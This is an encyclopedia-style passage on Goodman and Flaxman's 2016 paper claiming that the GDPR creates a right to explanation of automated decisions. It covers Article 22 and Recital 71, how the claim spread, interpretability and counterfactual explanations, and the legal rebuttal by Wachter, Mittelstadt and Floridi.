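# Goodman and Flaxman's 2016 claim that the GDPR creates a right to explanation

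## The paper, the law it read and how the claim spread

A right to explanation, in data protection law, is a person's legal claim to learn why an automated system made a particular decision about them. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant could ask the bank for the reasons, though writers differ on how much the bank would have to disclose. The idea that European Union law contains such a right owes much of its fame to a short paper by Bryce Goodman of the Oxford Internet Institute and Seth Flaxman of Oxford's statistics department. They posted the first version of *EU regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* on 28 June 2016. They wrote it for a workshop on human interpretability, the study of how to build models that people can understand, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. The intended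 readers were engineers and statisticians, few of whom would have had a copy of the law in front of them.

According to the paper's abstract, the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "will also create" a right to explanation, which would let users ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. Goodman and Flaxman expected this to cause industry a good deal of trouble, but welcomed it as a chance for researchers to design algorithms that avoid discrimination.

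### The law

The GDPR governs how organisations collect, store and use personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. The European Parliament adopted it on 14 April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It replaced the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which set out general rules that each member state carried out through its own national law. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state.

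The GDPR also brought in stronger penalties. The 1995 directive had left fines to each country, but the GDPR allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater. It also applies to companies outside Europe that process the data of people in the EU. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, as published in *AI Magazine* in 2017, Goodman and Flaxman pointed out that Google or Facebook could face fines in the billions. Companies would therefore have a strong financial reason to comply with a right to explanation, if the law contained one.

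Whether the GDPR creates a right to explanation depends partly on which part of the law one reads. The articles of an EU law are its binding rules. A preamble of numbered paragraphs, called recitals, comes before the articles and gives the reasons for them. Courts consult a recital when the meaning of an article is unclear, but a recital alone imposes no duty. Goodman and Flaxman noted in both versions of their paper that the preamble "is not itself law".

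Article 22 is the article on automated decisions. It has four paragraphs:

- **Article 22(1)** gives the data subject, the person whom the data concern, a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling. The right covers only decisions that have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.
- **Article 22(2)** makes three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), EU or national law may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must itself lay down measures to protect the person.
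- **Article 22(3)** deals with contract and consent. In those cases the controller must put safeguards in place: at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision.
- **Article 22(4)** bars these permitted decisions from resting on special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin or political opinions. It has exceptions for explicit consent and for substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

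The word "explanation" does not appear in any of Article 22's four paragraphs. It appears in Recital 71, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) printed with the rest of the law on 4 May 2016. The recital gives two examples of the decisions it covers, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention, and lists the safeguards that "should" accompany them. Like Article 22(3), it includes human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to challenge the decision. It also includes two items that the article lacks, "specific information to the data subject" and the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Much of the later legal argument is about how to interpret this difference.

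In the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) as the EU adopted it, Articles 13, 14 and 15 are binding and require the controller to disclose the existence of automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller must also describe the significance of the processing and its envisaged consequences for the person. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data directly from the person must provide this information at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere and allows at most a month, with exemptions, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort. Article 15 gives people a right of access on request, and Article 12 gives the controller a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. Neither Article 22 nor these three articles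 use the word "explanation", so anyone who claims the right has to derive it either from Article 22 read with its recital or from "meaningful information".

### Changes between the versions

The first version of the paper printed an "Article 11" on automated individual decision-making as an excerpt from the GDPR, but the text came from the Law Enforcement Directive. It matches Article 11 of that directive word for word, as the UK's archived copy of that part of the directive, *CHAPTER II Principles* (2020), confirms. The GDPR's own Article 11 is about processing that does not require the controller to identify anyone. The Law Enforcement Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), covers the processing of data by police, prosecutors and similar authorities. It is a companion to the GDPR, and both are dated 27 April 2016 and appeared in the same issue of the Official Journal. Goodman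 and Flaxman also described the GDPR as not yet final, eight weeks after the Official Journal had printed the final text.

Goodman and Flaxman relied on the directive by mistake. Its Article 11 instructs member states to pass laws, which they told readers the GDPR does not do. The article names human intervention as a safeguard but omits the rights to express a view and to contest the decision. The directive also does not govern the lenders, advertisers and social networks they had in mind. However, the words central to their claim, "an explanation of the decision reached", appear in the preambles to both laws, in Recital 38 of the directive and Recital 71 of the GDPR.

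Later versions dropped both the misplaced article and the quotation from the recital. In the abstract of an August 2016 revision, the law "will also effectively create" the right. By the 2017 magazine version, Goodman and Flaxman had changed this to "may also effectively create" and narrowed the right from any algorithmic decision about a person to one that "significantly affects" them. They added a note on that limit but gave no reason for the changes.

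The legal support changed more than the abstract did. In 2016, Goodman and Flaxman had quoted the preamble on "an explanation". In the 2017 magazine version, they quoted the phrase about the logic involved, from Articles 13 and 14, and used Recital 71 only to discuss discrimination. This moved the claim from a non-binding text to a binding one, but the binding text lacks the word "explanation". They also wrote that, on the surface, the GDPR merely reaffirms the 1995 directive's right to explanation, which seems inconsistent with saying that the GDPR would "create" one. If the older law already had the right, the newer one could at most have strengthened it, and the differences they went on to list (direct effect, fines, worldwide reach, easier routes to complaint and compensation) mostly concern enforcement.

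### The uptake

Most people met the claim in its first and boldest wording. The fullest record of who repeated it is in the opening footnotes of *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a 2017 reply by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, all affiliated with Goodman's own institute. They listed researchers, government bodies and media outlets. The list shows that many people were making the claim, but one has to read the texts to tell whether they all got it from Goodman and Flaxman.

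The news site Fusion plainly drew on the paper. Chiel (2016), in *EU citizens might get a 'right to explanation'*, named Goodman and Flaxman and said their paper had appeared "late last week", which dates the article to early July. Chiel also took the description of the law from them. The article quoted a ban on decisions with "an adverse legal effect", which is the police directive's wording; Article 22 of the GDPR does not contain the word "adverse". A reader, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, pointed out on Twitter that the law had already passed and could no longer change, and Fusion printed a correction.

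In other respects Chiel was more careful than many later writers. Chiel reported that the law itself did not mention such a right, and that Goodman and Flaxman had found it in a non-binding recital. The article also gave several paragraphs to the doubts of Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington. Calo thought a firm could escape the rule by putting a human, "however poorly trained or informed", in the process, since the decision would then no longer be solely automated. Calo also asked whether firms would have to explain to people the inputs behind the decision about them, or could give only a general account of how the system works. Wachter and colleagues nonetheless cited the Fusion article, "quoting Ryan Calo", when listing researchers who had claimed that the right exists, so their footnotes somewhat overstate how uncritical the reception was.

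The technology blog Techdirt reproduced the abstract with its original wording, "will also create," and reported that many people on Twitter were cheering. Techdirt thought a right to find out why an algorithm made a decision seemed like a good idea at first glance, but was hard to reconcile with systems that nobody fully understands. Wired also covered the GDPR in July, when Metz (2016) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Is Setting Up the Internet for a Huge Clash With Europe* of an "ideological confrontation" between the internet and the EU. Wachter and colleagues counted the article among those claiming that the GDPR creates a right to explanation.

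The most telling example is the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. Paragraph 46 states that the GDPR will create a "right to explanation" and defines the right in the words of Goodman and Flaxman's abstract, adding only "automated" before "algorithmic decision". The comma after "explanation" is inside the quotation mark, as in the paper, although the committee put such commas outside elsewhere. Yet the paragraph does not mention the paper. Its only footnote cites an earlier report by the same committee, from a parliamentary session that ended before the paper appeared. The committee also used the paper's unqualified "will create" from June, which Goodman and Flaxman had softened by October. It thus stated as law what had been a tentative reading by two academics, one of them a statistician.

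Quartz covered the committee's report the same day in *The UK could become a leader in AI ethics*. After describing the MPs' interest in transparency, the article said that such provisions were "already enshrined in law". It cited Article 22, credited the argument to academics at the Oxford Internet Institute, and linked to Fusion for the loopholes. A reader would have counted the committee and the Oxford academics as two authorities for the right, although the wording of paragraph 46 suggests that there was only one.

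The influence of Goodman and Flaxman's paper on the rest of the list is harder to trace. Besides the Commons committee, the list includes two public bodies. They are the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the national data protection regulator, for its 2016 overview of the GDPR, and the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, for a 2017 report on civil law rules for robotics. The other items are a January 2017 Forbes article by Bernard Marr, an October 2016 opinion piece by Liisa Jaakonsaari on the news site EurActiv, and the first edition of a set of ethical guidelines from the engineers' association IEEE. Wachter and colleagues did not trace where each of these got the idea. The Information Commissioner's Office could easily have found Recital 71 without help from a machine-learning workshop.

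Two of the researchers on the list may also have reached the claim independently. Francesca Rossi wrote a briefing on artificial intelligence for the European Parliament in 2016, and Mireille Hildebrandt wrote an essay on living with machine algorithms. By 2008 Hildebrandt had published work on profiling that Goodman and Flaxman quoted. The 1995 directive had already given people a right to know the logic behind automatic processing of their data, though few lawyers had paid it much attention and hardly anyone had gone to court over it. Specialists who knew that history could have seen a right to explanation in the GDPR without reading Goodman and Flaxman's paper. The paper contributed a memorable name for the right, which appears in quotation marks in its title, and an audience of machine-learning researchers who had not been reading data protection law.

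Opponents of the right, like its supporters, assumed that it existed. On 25 January 2017 Nick Wallace, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, attacked it as harmful. Wallace (2017), in *EU's Right to Explanation*, wrote that the GDPR "includes a right to obtain an explanation of decisions made by algorithms", and that this would do little for consumers while slowing the development of AI in Europe. Wallace considered the standard it set for developers often unnecessary and infeasible. If the EU would not reopen the matter, Wallace wanted member states to pass national laws with reasonable alternatives for cases where an AI system cannot produce a legible explanation. The argument assumes a strong right, one that covers the reasons for a decision even when nobody can extract them from the model. Wallace would have had much less to object to in a weaker duty, such as a duty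 to give the general account that Calo had described six months earlier.

The claim also became broader as it spread. In *Why the EU's 'Right to an explanation' is big news*, an article for the Ethics Centre in Australia, Schwartz (2018) told EU residents that they could now ask Netflix why it had recommended *The Crown* and not *Stranger Things*. Article 22(1) requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and it is hard to see a viewing recommendation as one. Schwartz was not solely responsible for this broad reading, since Goodman and Flaxman had listed recommendation systems first among the algorithms that the law might prohibit.

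Some readers did revise their view. In May 2018, the week the GDPR took effect, the Commons committee published another report on algorithms. This report, on the UK Parliament's website, quoted Article 22 itself. According to Civil Service World's *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude*, the MPs now described the provisions for a right to explanation as not legally binding and regretted that the government had not gone beyond them. By 2019 the question was in open dispute among computer scientists. *GDPR Anti-Patterns* (2019), a paper on cloud systems, presented it as a disagreement between two groups at Oxford. One group held that the law establishes the right and that designers should therefore build for interpretability, while the other held that the law falls short of establishing it.

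### Why lawyers answered

The second of those groups was Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. By the time they wrote, the claim had grown beyond what was in the paper. They described it as a right to an explanation of *all* decisions by automated or artificially intelligent systems, legally binding from 2018. They complained of "significant hype", as people expected the right to empower them against companies and data-intensive industries expected it to disrupt their business by making them explain methods that might be inscrutable. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, wrote before the law took effect that its provisions on automated decisions were causing "consternation" among lawyers and engineers.

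Wachter and colleagues also wanted stronger legislation. They thought the GDPR gave people only a limited "right to be informed", less than the headlines suggested, and that its vague language could leave it "toothless". If people believed that a right to explanation was already law, they would not press for legislation to create it. The paper came out about a year before the GDPR took effect and ended with a list of legislative steps that could still strengthen the regulation.

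## What the paper argued, and whether a model can be explained

Goodman and Flaxman never set out their argument in steps, but from the August 2016 revision onwards it has four:

1. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. This catches a wide range of algorithms, including those behind recommendations, credit and insurance scoring, online advertising and social networks.
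2. Where an exception lets such a decision go ahead, the controller must still provide safeguards.
3. Articles 13 and 14 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".
4. The law therefore asks for explanations of algorithmic decisions.

The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Goodman and Flaxman first told readers to distinguish the notification and access rights of Articles 13 to 15 from the safeguards of Article 22. They then wrote that Article 22 names no safeguard beyond human intervention, although their own excerpt from it also lists the rights to express a view and to contest the decision. In the same sentence they turned to Articles 13 and 14 to fill the gap, treating a notification right as a safeguard. They then asked what it takes "to explain an algorithm's decision", without arguing that information about a system's logic is the same as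 an explanation of a decision.

Recital 71, which uses the word "explanation", would have helped Goodman and Flaxman here, but the revised paper cited it only on discrimination and didn't mention that wording.

### Discrimination as the reason for wanting explanations

The half of the paper on discrimination gives the reason for wanting explanations. A model trained on past lending records learns any unfairness in them, and an accurate model will reproduce it. Article 22(4) and Recital 71 address this problem with special rules for sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, religion or health. Goodman and Flaxman asked how far those rules extend.

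Goodman and Flaxman considered two interpretations of the rules. On the minimal interpretation, the rules cover only variables that are explicitly sensitive, which they concluded would make the rule ineffective. A lender could delete the race column and keep using postcodes, but if a district has many minority residents, the model would still in effect take race into account. On the maximal interpretation, the rules also cover every variable that correlates with a sensitive one, which they concluded was infeasible. The lender would then have to drop postcodes too, but postcodes also carry legitimate information about who defaults, and a model without any such variables might be almost useless. Deloitte consultants had told a conference of actuaries that they could use sources such as shopping history to predict a life insurance applicant's health about as accurately as a medical exam could.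 In a large dataset, it may be impossible even to list all the variables that correlate with sensitive ones.

Goodman and Flaxman also described a problem they called uncertainty bias. It arises when a dataset contains few members of a group, which makes predictions about them less certain, and the decision rule penalises uncertainty. To illustrate it, they generated artificial datasets of 500 people, white and non-white, in which everyone had a 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate each person's chance of repayment with a 95 per cent confidence interval. The imaginary lender approved a loan only if the lower end of that interval was above 90 per cent. White applicants always got the loan, but non-white applicants, who were just as likely to repay, were refused whenever they made up less than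 about 30 per cent of the population.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the 30 per cent comes from. Suppose that group membership is the model's only input and that exactly 95 per cent of each group in the sample repay. Logistic regression works on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale 95 per cent is 2.944 and 90 per cent is 2.197, which leaves a margin of 0.747. The interval reaches 1.96 standard errors below the estimate, and for a group of n people the standard error is 1/√(n × 0.95 × 0.05). The group gets its loans only if

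1.96 / √(0.0475 n) < 0.747

which means that n must be at least 145, or 29 per cent of 500.

| Members of the group | Share of 500 people | Lower end of the interval | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 84.2% | Refused |
| 100 | 20% | 88.5% | Refused |
| 145 | 29% | just over 90% | Approved |
| 250 | 50% | 91.5% | Approved |

The same calculation in percentages instead of log-odds would require only 73 people, about 15 per cent, because near the top of the range a log-odds interval extends further down than up.

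The calculation also shows that the threshold is a number of people rather than a share of the dataset. In a dataset of 5,000 people, 145 is less than 3 per cent, so a large lender would have enough data on most broad groups. The problem would return once a model combined occupation, location and spending habits, since some combinations are rare however large the dataset. Goodman and Flaxman made that point, and added that a small initial bias can grow when a system's own decisions determine which new data it collects. Their claim that removing variables does not address uncertainty bias is less convincing. If race is the only input, deleting it puts all 500 people in one group and everyone gets a loan. The claim holds for models with more inputs, where other variables still identify the small group.

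Goodman and Flaxman concluded that "human-intelligible explanations" were needed, since nobody can correct discrimination without understanding how it arises. That is reasonable, but an explanation given to one person may be a poor way to find discrimination. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the lawyers' group at Oxford, took this view in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), written with Chris Russell, a machine-learning researcher. Although they were proposing a new kind of explanation, the three thought that large-scale statistical analysis was likely to be the best tool for uncovering systematic bias. The loan simulation supports them. A refused applicant could learn, truthfully, that the lender had too little data on similar people and might see nothing wrong with that, while a count of refusals by race would expose the pattern at once.

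### Barriers to explaining a model

Goodman and Flaxman relied on Jenna Burrell's work for the technical half of their argument. Her *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep its system secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the system may be opaque because of how machine learning works. In the third case, a model that optimises over a very large number of variables does not reach its outputs in steps that a person can follow.

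Goodman and Flaxman considered whether the GDPR addresses each of these barriers. Article 13 partly addresses secrecy, although they were unsure whether it would make companies disclose their algorithms or training data. Article 12, which requires intelligible language, is meant to address the lack of expertise. They found no provision for the third barrier and left it to algorithm designers.

Goodman and Flaxman also argued that any adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could tell, for example, whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant, or which features matter most. They then described a trade-off between what a model can represent and how easily it can be interpreted. A linear model gives each input a single weight, which anyone can read off, but it can represent only simple relationships.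 More flexible methods, such as random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, are harder to interpret. Goodman and Flaxman thought neural networks were perhaps the worst case, and asked "what hope is there" of explaining the weights of a multilayer network.

However, their minimum for an explanation concerns how outputs depend on inputs, which one can study by changing the inputs and observing the outputs, without explaining the weights. Goodman and Flaxman knew this, because they next mentioned promising research on measuring each input's influence just by querying the model. Their standard is therefore easier to meet than their question about neural networks suggests.

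The trade-off is also less strict than Goodman and Flaxman made it sound. Interpretability trades off against the range of relationships a model *can* represent, and a particular dataset may not need that range. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe how the same training process can yield many models that perform almost equally well but give different predictions for individual people. They note that a developer can then use interpretability to choose between the models. The trade-off still exists, however. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, and Michael Veale, then a doctoral researcher at University College London, pointed out that systems with more variables typically perform better. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) they asked why anyone would use an opaque model if an interpretable one did exactly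 as well, and one possible reason is that the developer never looked for an interpretable one.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2017), a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, were more optimistic about feasibility. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, they compared the explanations that the law already demands of people with those that AI systems could provide. They found that explanation at that level should generally be technically feasible, though sometimes onerous, and recommended that AI systems be held, for now, to a standard similar to the one for humans. Goodman and Flaxman also ended their paper optimistically. They thought that algorithms, properly applied, could be more transparent than the people they replaced, whose judgements are also open to irrelevant and improper influences.

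### Explaining a decision from outside

Whether a model can be explained depends largely on what the explanation is about. Edwards and Veale separated model-centric explanations, which describe the whole system, from subject-centric ones, which start from one person's data. A model-centric explanation might cover the model's purpose, training data and error rates, along with a simplified version of its logic. Everyone gets the same explanation, and for a complex model it is either unwieldy or too rough to be much use to any one person. A subject-centric explanation covers only the part of the model around one case. It might tell the person what change in the data would have altered the result, which past cases were most similar, who else received the same treatment, or how often the model is wrong about people like them.

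Some of these methods need access to the model's internal structure. Others build a simpler model of its behaviour from queries alone, which Edwards and Veale thought less likely to expose trade secrets. But they did not think every system could be explained. LinkedIn had said it held more than 100,000 variables on each user. If a prediction depends on how long someone hesitates before a click, people may have no ready concept for the pattern the model is using.

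The best-known method for explaining a decision without looking inside the model is the counterfactual explanation of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding the model.

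To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the person's real record x but gives the desired result y′. It keeps the model f fixed and looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises records that miss the desired result, and the second, d, measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The computer increases λ until the result is close enough to the target. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended a distance that adds up the changes in each variable, scaled by how much that variable usually differs between people. This distance tends to produce altered records in which only a few variables change, which keeps the explanation short.

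They tried the method on data about American law students. A small neural network, with 941 weights, predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the entrance exam score, and they searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. At first the search returned impossible results, such as fractional values for race. Once they restricted race to its two recorded values, every counterfactual for a black student included changing the student's race to white. This gave them direct evidence, without inspecting the weights, that the network's predictions depended on race.

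The example also shows how much the counterfactual depends on the choice of distance measure. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an unscaled distance, the counterfactual was a white student with an average of 5.3 and a score of 28.9. When each variable was scaled by its spread, it was a white student with an average of 3.4 and a score of 33.4. The first would require impossible grades and the second a better exam score, though both are true of the same model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore suggested giving people several counterfactuals, chosen to take into account what they can change.

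They also acknowledged that a counterfactual that changes race can show that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. For example, the counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, even though they came from the same biased network.

Even so, counterfactuals answer a large part of the technical worry in the 2016 paper. One counterfactual shows only one of the ways in which inputs affect the prediction, which is less than the paper's minimum for an explanation, but a company can provide one even for a model whose weights no one can interpret. Burrell's third barrier makes a complete account of a neural network very hard, but the company can still tell a person something true and specific about a decision.

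### Whether the explanation helps

Edwards and Veale doubted that explanation was the remedy most people needed. They reviewed the cases that had made the public uneasy about algorithms and found that the people affected often wanted the outcome reversed. Mario Costeja González, whose case established the EU's "right to be forgotten", wanted Google to stop showing a link to an old newspaper page about a debt he had repaid long before. He apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked it so high. An explanation would also have done little for the teenager whose father, in a much-repeated story, learned of her pregnancy from targeted offers by the American retailer Target.

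Other harms fall on groups. Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, searched for 2,184 racially associated names and found that names associated with black people brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. On one of the two websites she studied, these names were 25 per cent more likely to bring up such an advertisement. Someone who saw one of the advertisements could not have discovered the pattern from an explanation of that advertisement alone.

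Edwards and Veale accepted that an explanation might well help someone overturn a refusal of credit, bail or welfare. But they suspected that explanations would be worst for the people most likely to ask for them. Someone who finds a decision strange may well be an unusual case, and a simplified account of a model leaves out unusual cases. They had no data on this and said the research had yet to be done.

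Edwards and Veale also compared explanation with online consent, which people give by ticking a box under terms they have not read. Most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to use even a good explanation, so a right to one could turn into what they called a "transparency fallacy". In a shorter article, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they argued that providing information about a model's logic is more technically feasible than people commonly think, but risks creating an illusion of remedy. They preferred to have regulators and civil society groups examine whole systems, and to use the GDPR's tools for better design, such as impact assessments before a system goes into use. This is a good case against relying on explanations alone, but a weaker one against having them, since an applicant can ask for reasons while a regulator audits the lender.

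The harder question for the loan applicant is whether an explanation can show that the refusal was wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Counterfactuals clearly serve the third aim, but Freiesleben and colleagues proved in May 2026 that they help much less with contesting a decision than many researchers had assumed.

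Suppose a refused applicant receives a counterfactual, an imaginary record that the model would approve, and it is so close to the real one that the two clearly deserve the same answer. The model must be wrong about one of them, but perhaps the imaginary applicant should have been refused as well. The applicant has then found an error, as one could in most models, without showing that the refusal was wrong. This reasoning also assumes that similar cases deserve the same answer, but a lender may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

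Freiesleben and colleagues reached similar results for two other popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around a single case. If it indicates that asking for a *larger* loan would improve the chance of approval, the predicted probabilities are probably wrong somewhere near the applicant, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision. Anchors looks for a set of facts that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases. If that set conflicts with common sense, this again shows only that some nearby decision is wrong.

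These proofs concern mistaken predictions, judged by the lender's own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues did not address discrimination, so the law students' counterfactuals are still useful as evidence that race affected a result. But applicants who simply think they would have repaid cannot prove it with any of the three methods.

Other work concerns how people read explanations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each explanation come with a plain statement of which conclusions it does and does not support. It gives worked examples for loan counterfactuals and for SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Some financial institutions now use language models to turn such output into prose for their staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that this prose may sound plausible without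 accurately describing how the underlying model works. The applicant would then be worse off than with a bare list of numbers, because a fluent false reason is harder to question.

Freiesleben and colleagues also identified three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement between equally good models. If a lender trained 100 models in the same way, and 40 would approve an applicant whom 60 would refuse, at least 40 are wrong whichever answer is correct, so a model picked at random from that process has roughly a 40 per cent chance or more of being wrong about that person. The second is an error in the data. To show this, the applicant needs to see the record the lender used and try the corrected values in the model. The third is relevant evidence that the model didn't use. A student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts of the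 essay, which a fair examiner would have to take into account.

All of this would cost companies more than providing a counterfactual. They would have to train extra models, let people query the one in use, and pay someone to read what applicants send in. Some would also object that this exposes proprietary information. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledged the burden, but questioned whether a company should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people what they need to contest it.

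## The first possible basis: the safeguards in Article 22 and Recital 71

Wachter and colleagues posted their reply to Goodman and Flaxman on 24 January 2017, though it is dated 28 December 2016. Before turning to the law, they asked what people mean by an explanation and drew two distinctions.

One concerns the subject of the explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* describes how a decision system works in general, for instance its criteria or its decision tree. An explanation of a *specific decision* gives the reasons for one result about one person, such as the weight each feature had in that case. The other distinction concerns timing. An *ex ante* explanation comes before the decision and an *ex post* explanation comes after it. Wachter and colleagues illustrated both with a credit-scoring company:

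| | Before the score (ex ante) | After the score (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **System functionality** | The types of data used, the purpose of the score, and its possible effect on an interest rate | The same information |
| **Specific decision** | Normally impossible, because there is no decision yet | The person's score, the data considered in that case and their weights |

They allowed one exception to the "impossible" box. If the model is simple and the company discloses it in full, an applicant could in principle work out the result in advance.

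The press had described a right to an ex post explanation of a specific decision. Recital 71 describes the same right, since it refers to "the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues accused Goodman and Flaxman of deriving this right by wrongly combining the binding safeguards of Article 22, the non-binding recital, and the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to notify people about automated decisions.

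The charge is only partly fair. Goodman and Flaxman did treat Articles 13 and 14 as if they completed Article 22. But Wachter and colleagues were quoting the August 2016 revision, which no longer used Recital 71 to support the right. Reading Article 22 together with the recital's mention of an "explanation" gives a better argument than the revised paper's, and Wachter and colleagues' objections are best tested against that argument.

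### Whether the safeguards include an explanation

Article 22(3) lists three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. It does not list an explanation, and Wachter and colleagues considered this unambiguous. A controller that offers all three has met the minimum, and its automated decisions are lawful.

Article 22 requires "suitable measures" and introduces its three listed safeguards with "at least", so suitable measures may need to include more than those three. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In a 2014 draft, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, introduced the same safeguards with "such as", which would have made them only examples. The final wording made them compulsory but left the list open. An open list does not show that an explanation is one of the required measures, so the argument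 for including it also needs Recital 71.

In answering the argument from Recital 71, Wachter and colleagues rely on *Casa Fleischhandels* (Case 215/88), a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that a recital may cast light on how to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". Recital 71 therefore cannot create a right by itself, but a court may still consult it to decide which measures are "suitable". Ugo Pagallo, whom Wachter and colleagues cited as an opposing voice, went further and argued that recitals can alter the rules in the articles, but the argument for an explanation does not depend on this. In its 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court itself used Recital 71 to support a broad reading of "decision" in Article 22(1). It could use the recital to read "suitable measures" in the same way, though this would add a duty to the article,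 which is a bigger step than interpreting a word already there.

The drafting history is Wachter and colleagues' best evidence. The European Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. Parliament then added one to the binding article, which would have entitled people to a human assessment and to "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council left the explanation out of its version of the article and suggested adding it to the recital, and the final law followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had deliberately made the right non-binding.

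That convincingly explains why the word "explanation" is missing from Article 22. But the legislators could have deleted it altogether, and instead they kept it in Recital 71, which courts consult when an article is unclear. This looks like a compromise between Parliament and the Council, and it may have left the matter to judges.

Parliament's earlier draft also suggests another reading of what the recital promises. In that draft, "such assessment" plainly meant the assessment by a human. A person would have reviewed a refused applicant's case and then explained the decision reached after that review. The final recital refers to human *intervention* but keeps the words "such assessment", which no longer have an obvious meaning. Wachter and colleagues took the phrase to mean an explanation of the automated decision. On the older meaning, the applicant would get the reviewer's reasons, which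 a reviewer can give without being able to interpret a neural network. The right would then be easier to comply with than either Goodman and Flaxman or their critics supposed.

Wachter and colleagues also objected on grounds of legal certainty. Authorities can fine controllers heavily, and fining a company for breaching a duty that the law never clearly stated would conflict with the rule of law. This is a good reason not to begin with a fine, but a weaker reason for a court not to order a lender to give one applicant the reasons for its decision.

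### Contesting a decision without knowing the reasons

The best argument for the right starts from the word "contest", which does appear in the binding article. An applicant who does not know why a lender refused the loan can say little more than that the refusal seems wrong. Even Wachter and colleagues accepted that future courts might read a right to explanation into the safeguards, because without one a person might be unable to use the rights to contest a decision or express a view. They added that such a court could draw on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They considered this one of the two most plausible of the four ways they could imagine a right to explanation emerging. Their title is therefore more categorical than their position, which was that the GDPR did not *yet* require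 explanations of specific decisions.

Others were more willing to infer a duty to explain from the right to contest a decision. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, legal scholars at the University of Oslo, wrote in 2017 that a fair process for contesting decisions arguably includes a qualified duty to give reasons. The Article 29 Working Party, the body of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, took a similar view in its guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018. It included an explanation in its list of safeguards, as the recital does, and said that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis the controller made it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the authorities that enforce the law.

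Wachter and colleagues cited the UK's Data Protection Act 1998 as a precedent for a right to contest that worked without reasons being given. People could require a company to retake an automated decision, but the Act gave them no way to assess the original one. However, the Act implemented the 1995 directive, whose only named safeguard was a chance to express one's view. The GDPR added rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. If contesting meant only asking someone to look again, it would add very little to the right to human intervention, which appears in the same sentence.

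German law under the same directive let people who had received an unfavourable automated decision ask for the main reasons and have them explained. One legal commentary held that the explanation could be short, as long as the person could understand why the decision had gone against them. So an explanation was a workable safeguard in a large member state years before the GDPR. But Wachter and colleagues pointed out that Germany had voluntarily written this duty into its statute, going beyond what the directive required.

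The argument that people need an explanation to contest a decision is persuasive on balance, but the wording of Article 22 does not require a court to accept it. In a 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice linked receiving reasons to being able to contest a decision. However, it was interpreting the right of access in Article 15, so it did not need to decide whether Article 22(3) requires an explanation on its own.

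Even if a court found a right to explanation in Article 22(3), that right would not cover automated decisions that national or EU law authorises, which might include tax assessments. Recital 71 calls for its safeguards "in any case", but this is again wider than the article.

### Which decisions Article 22 covers

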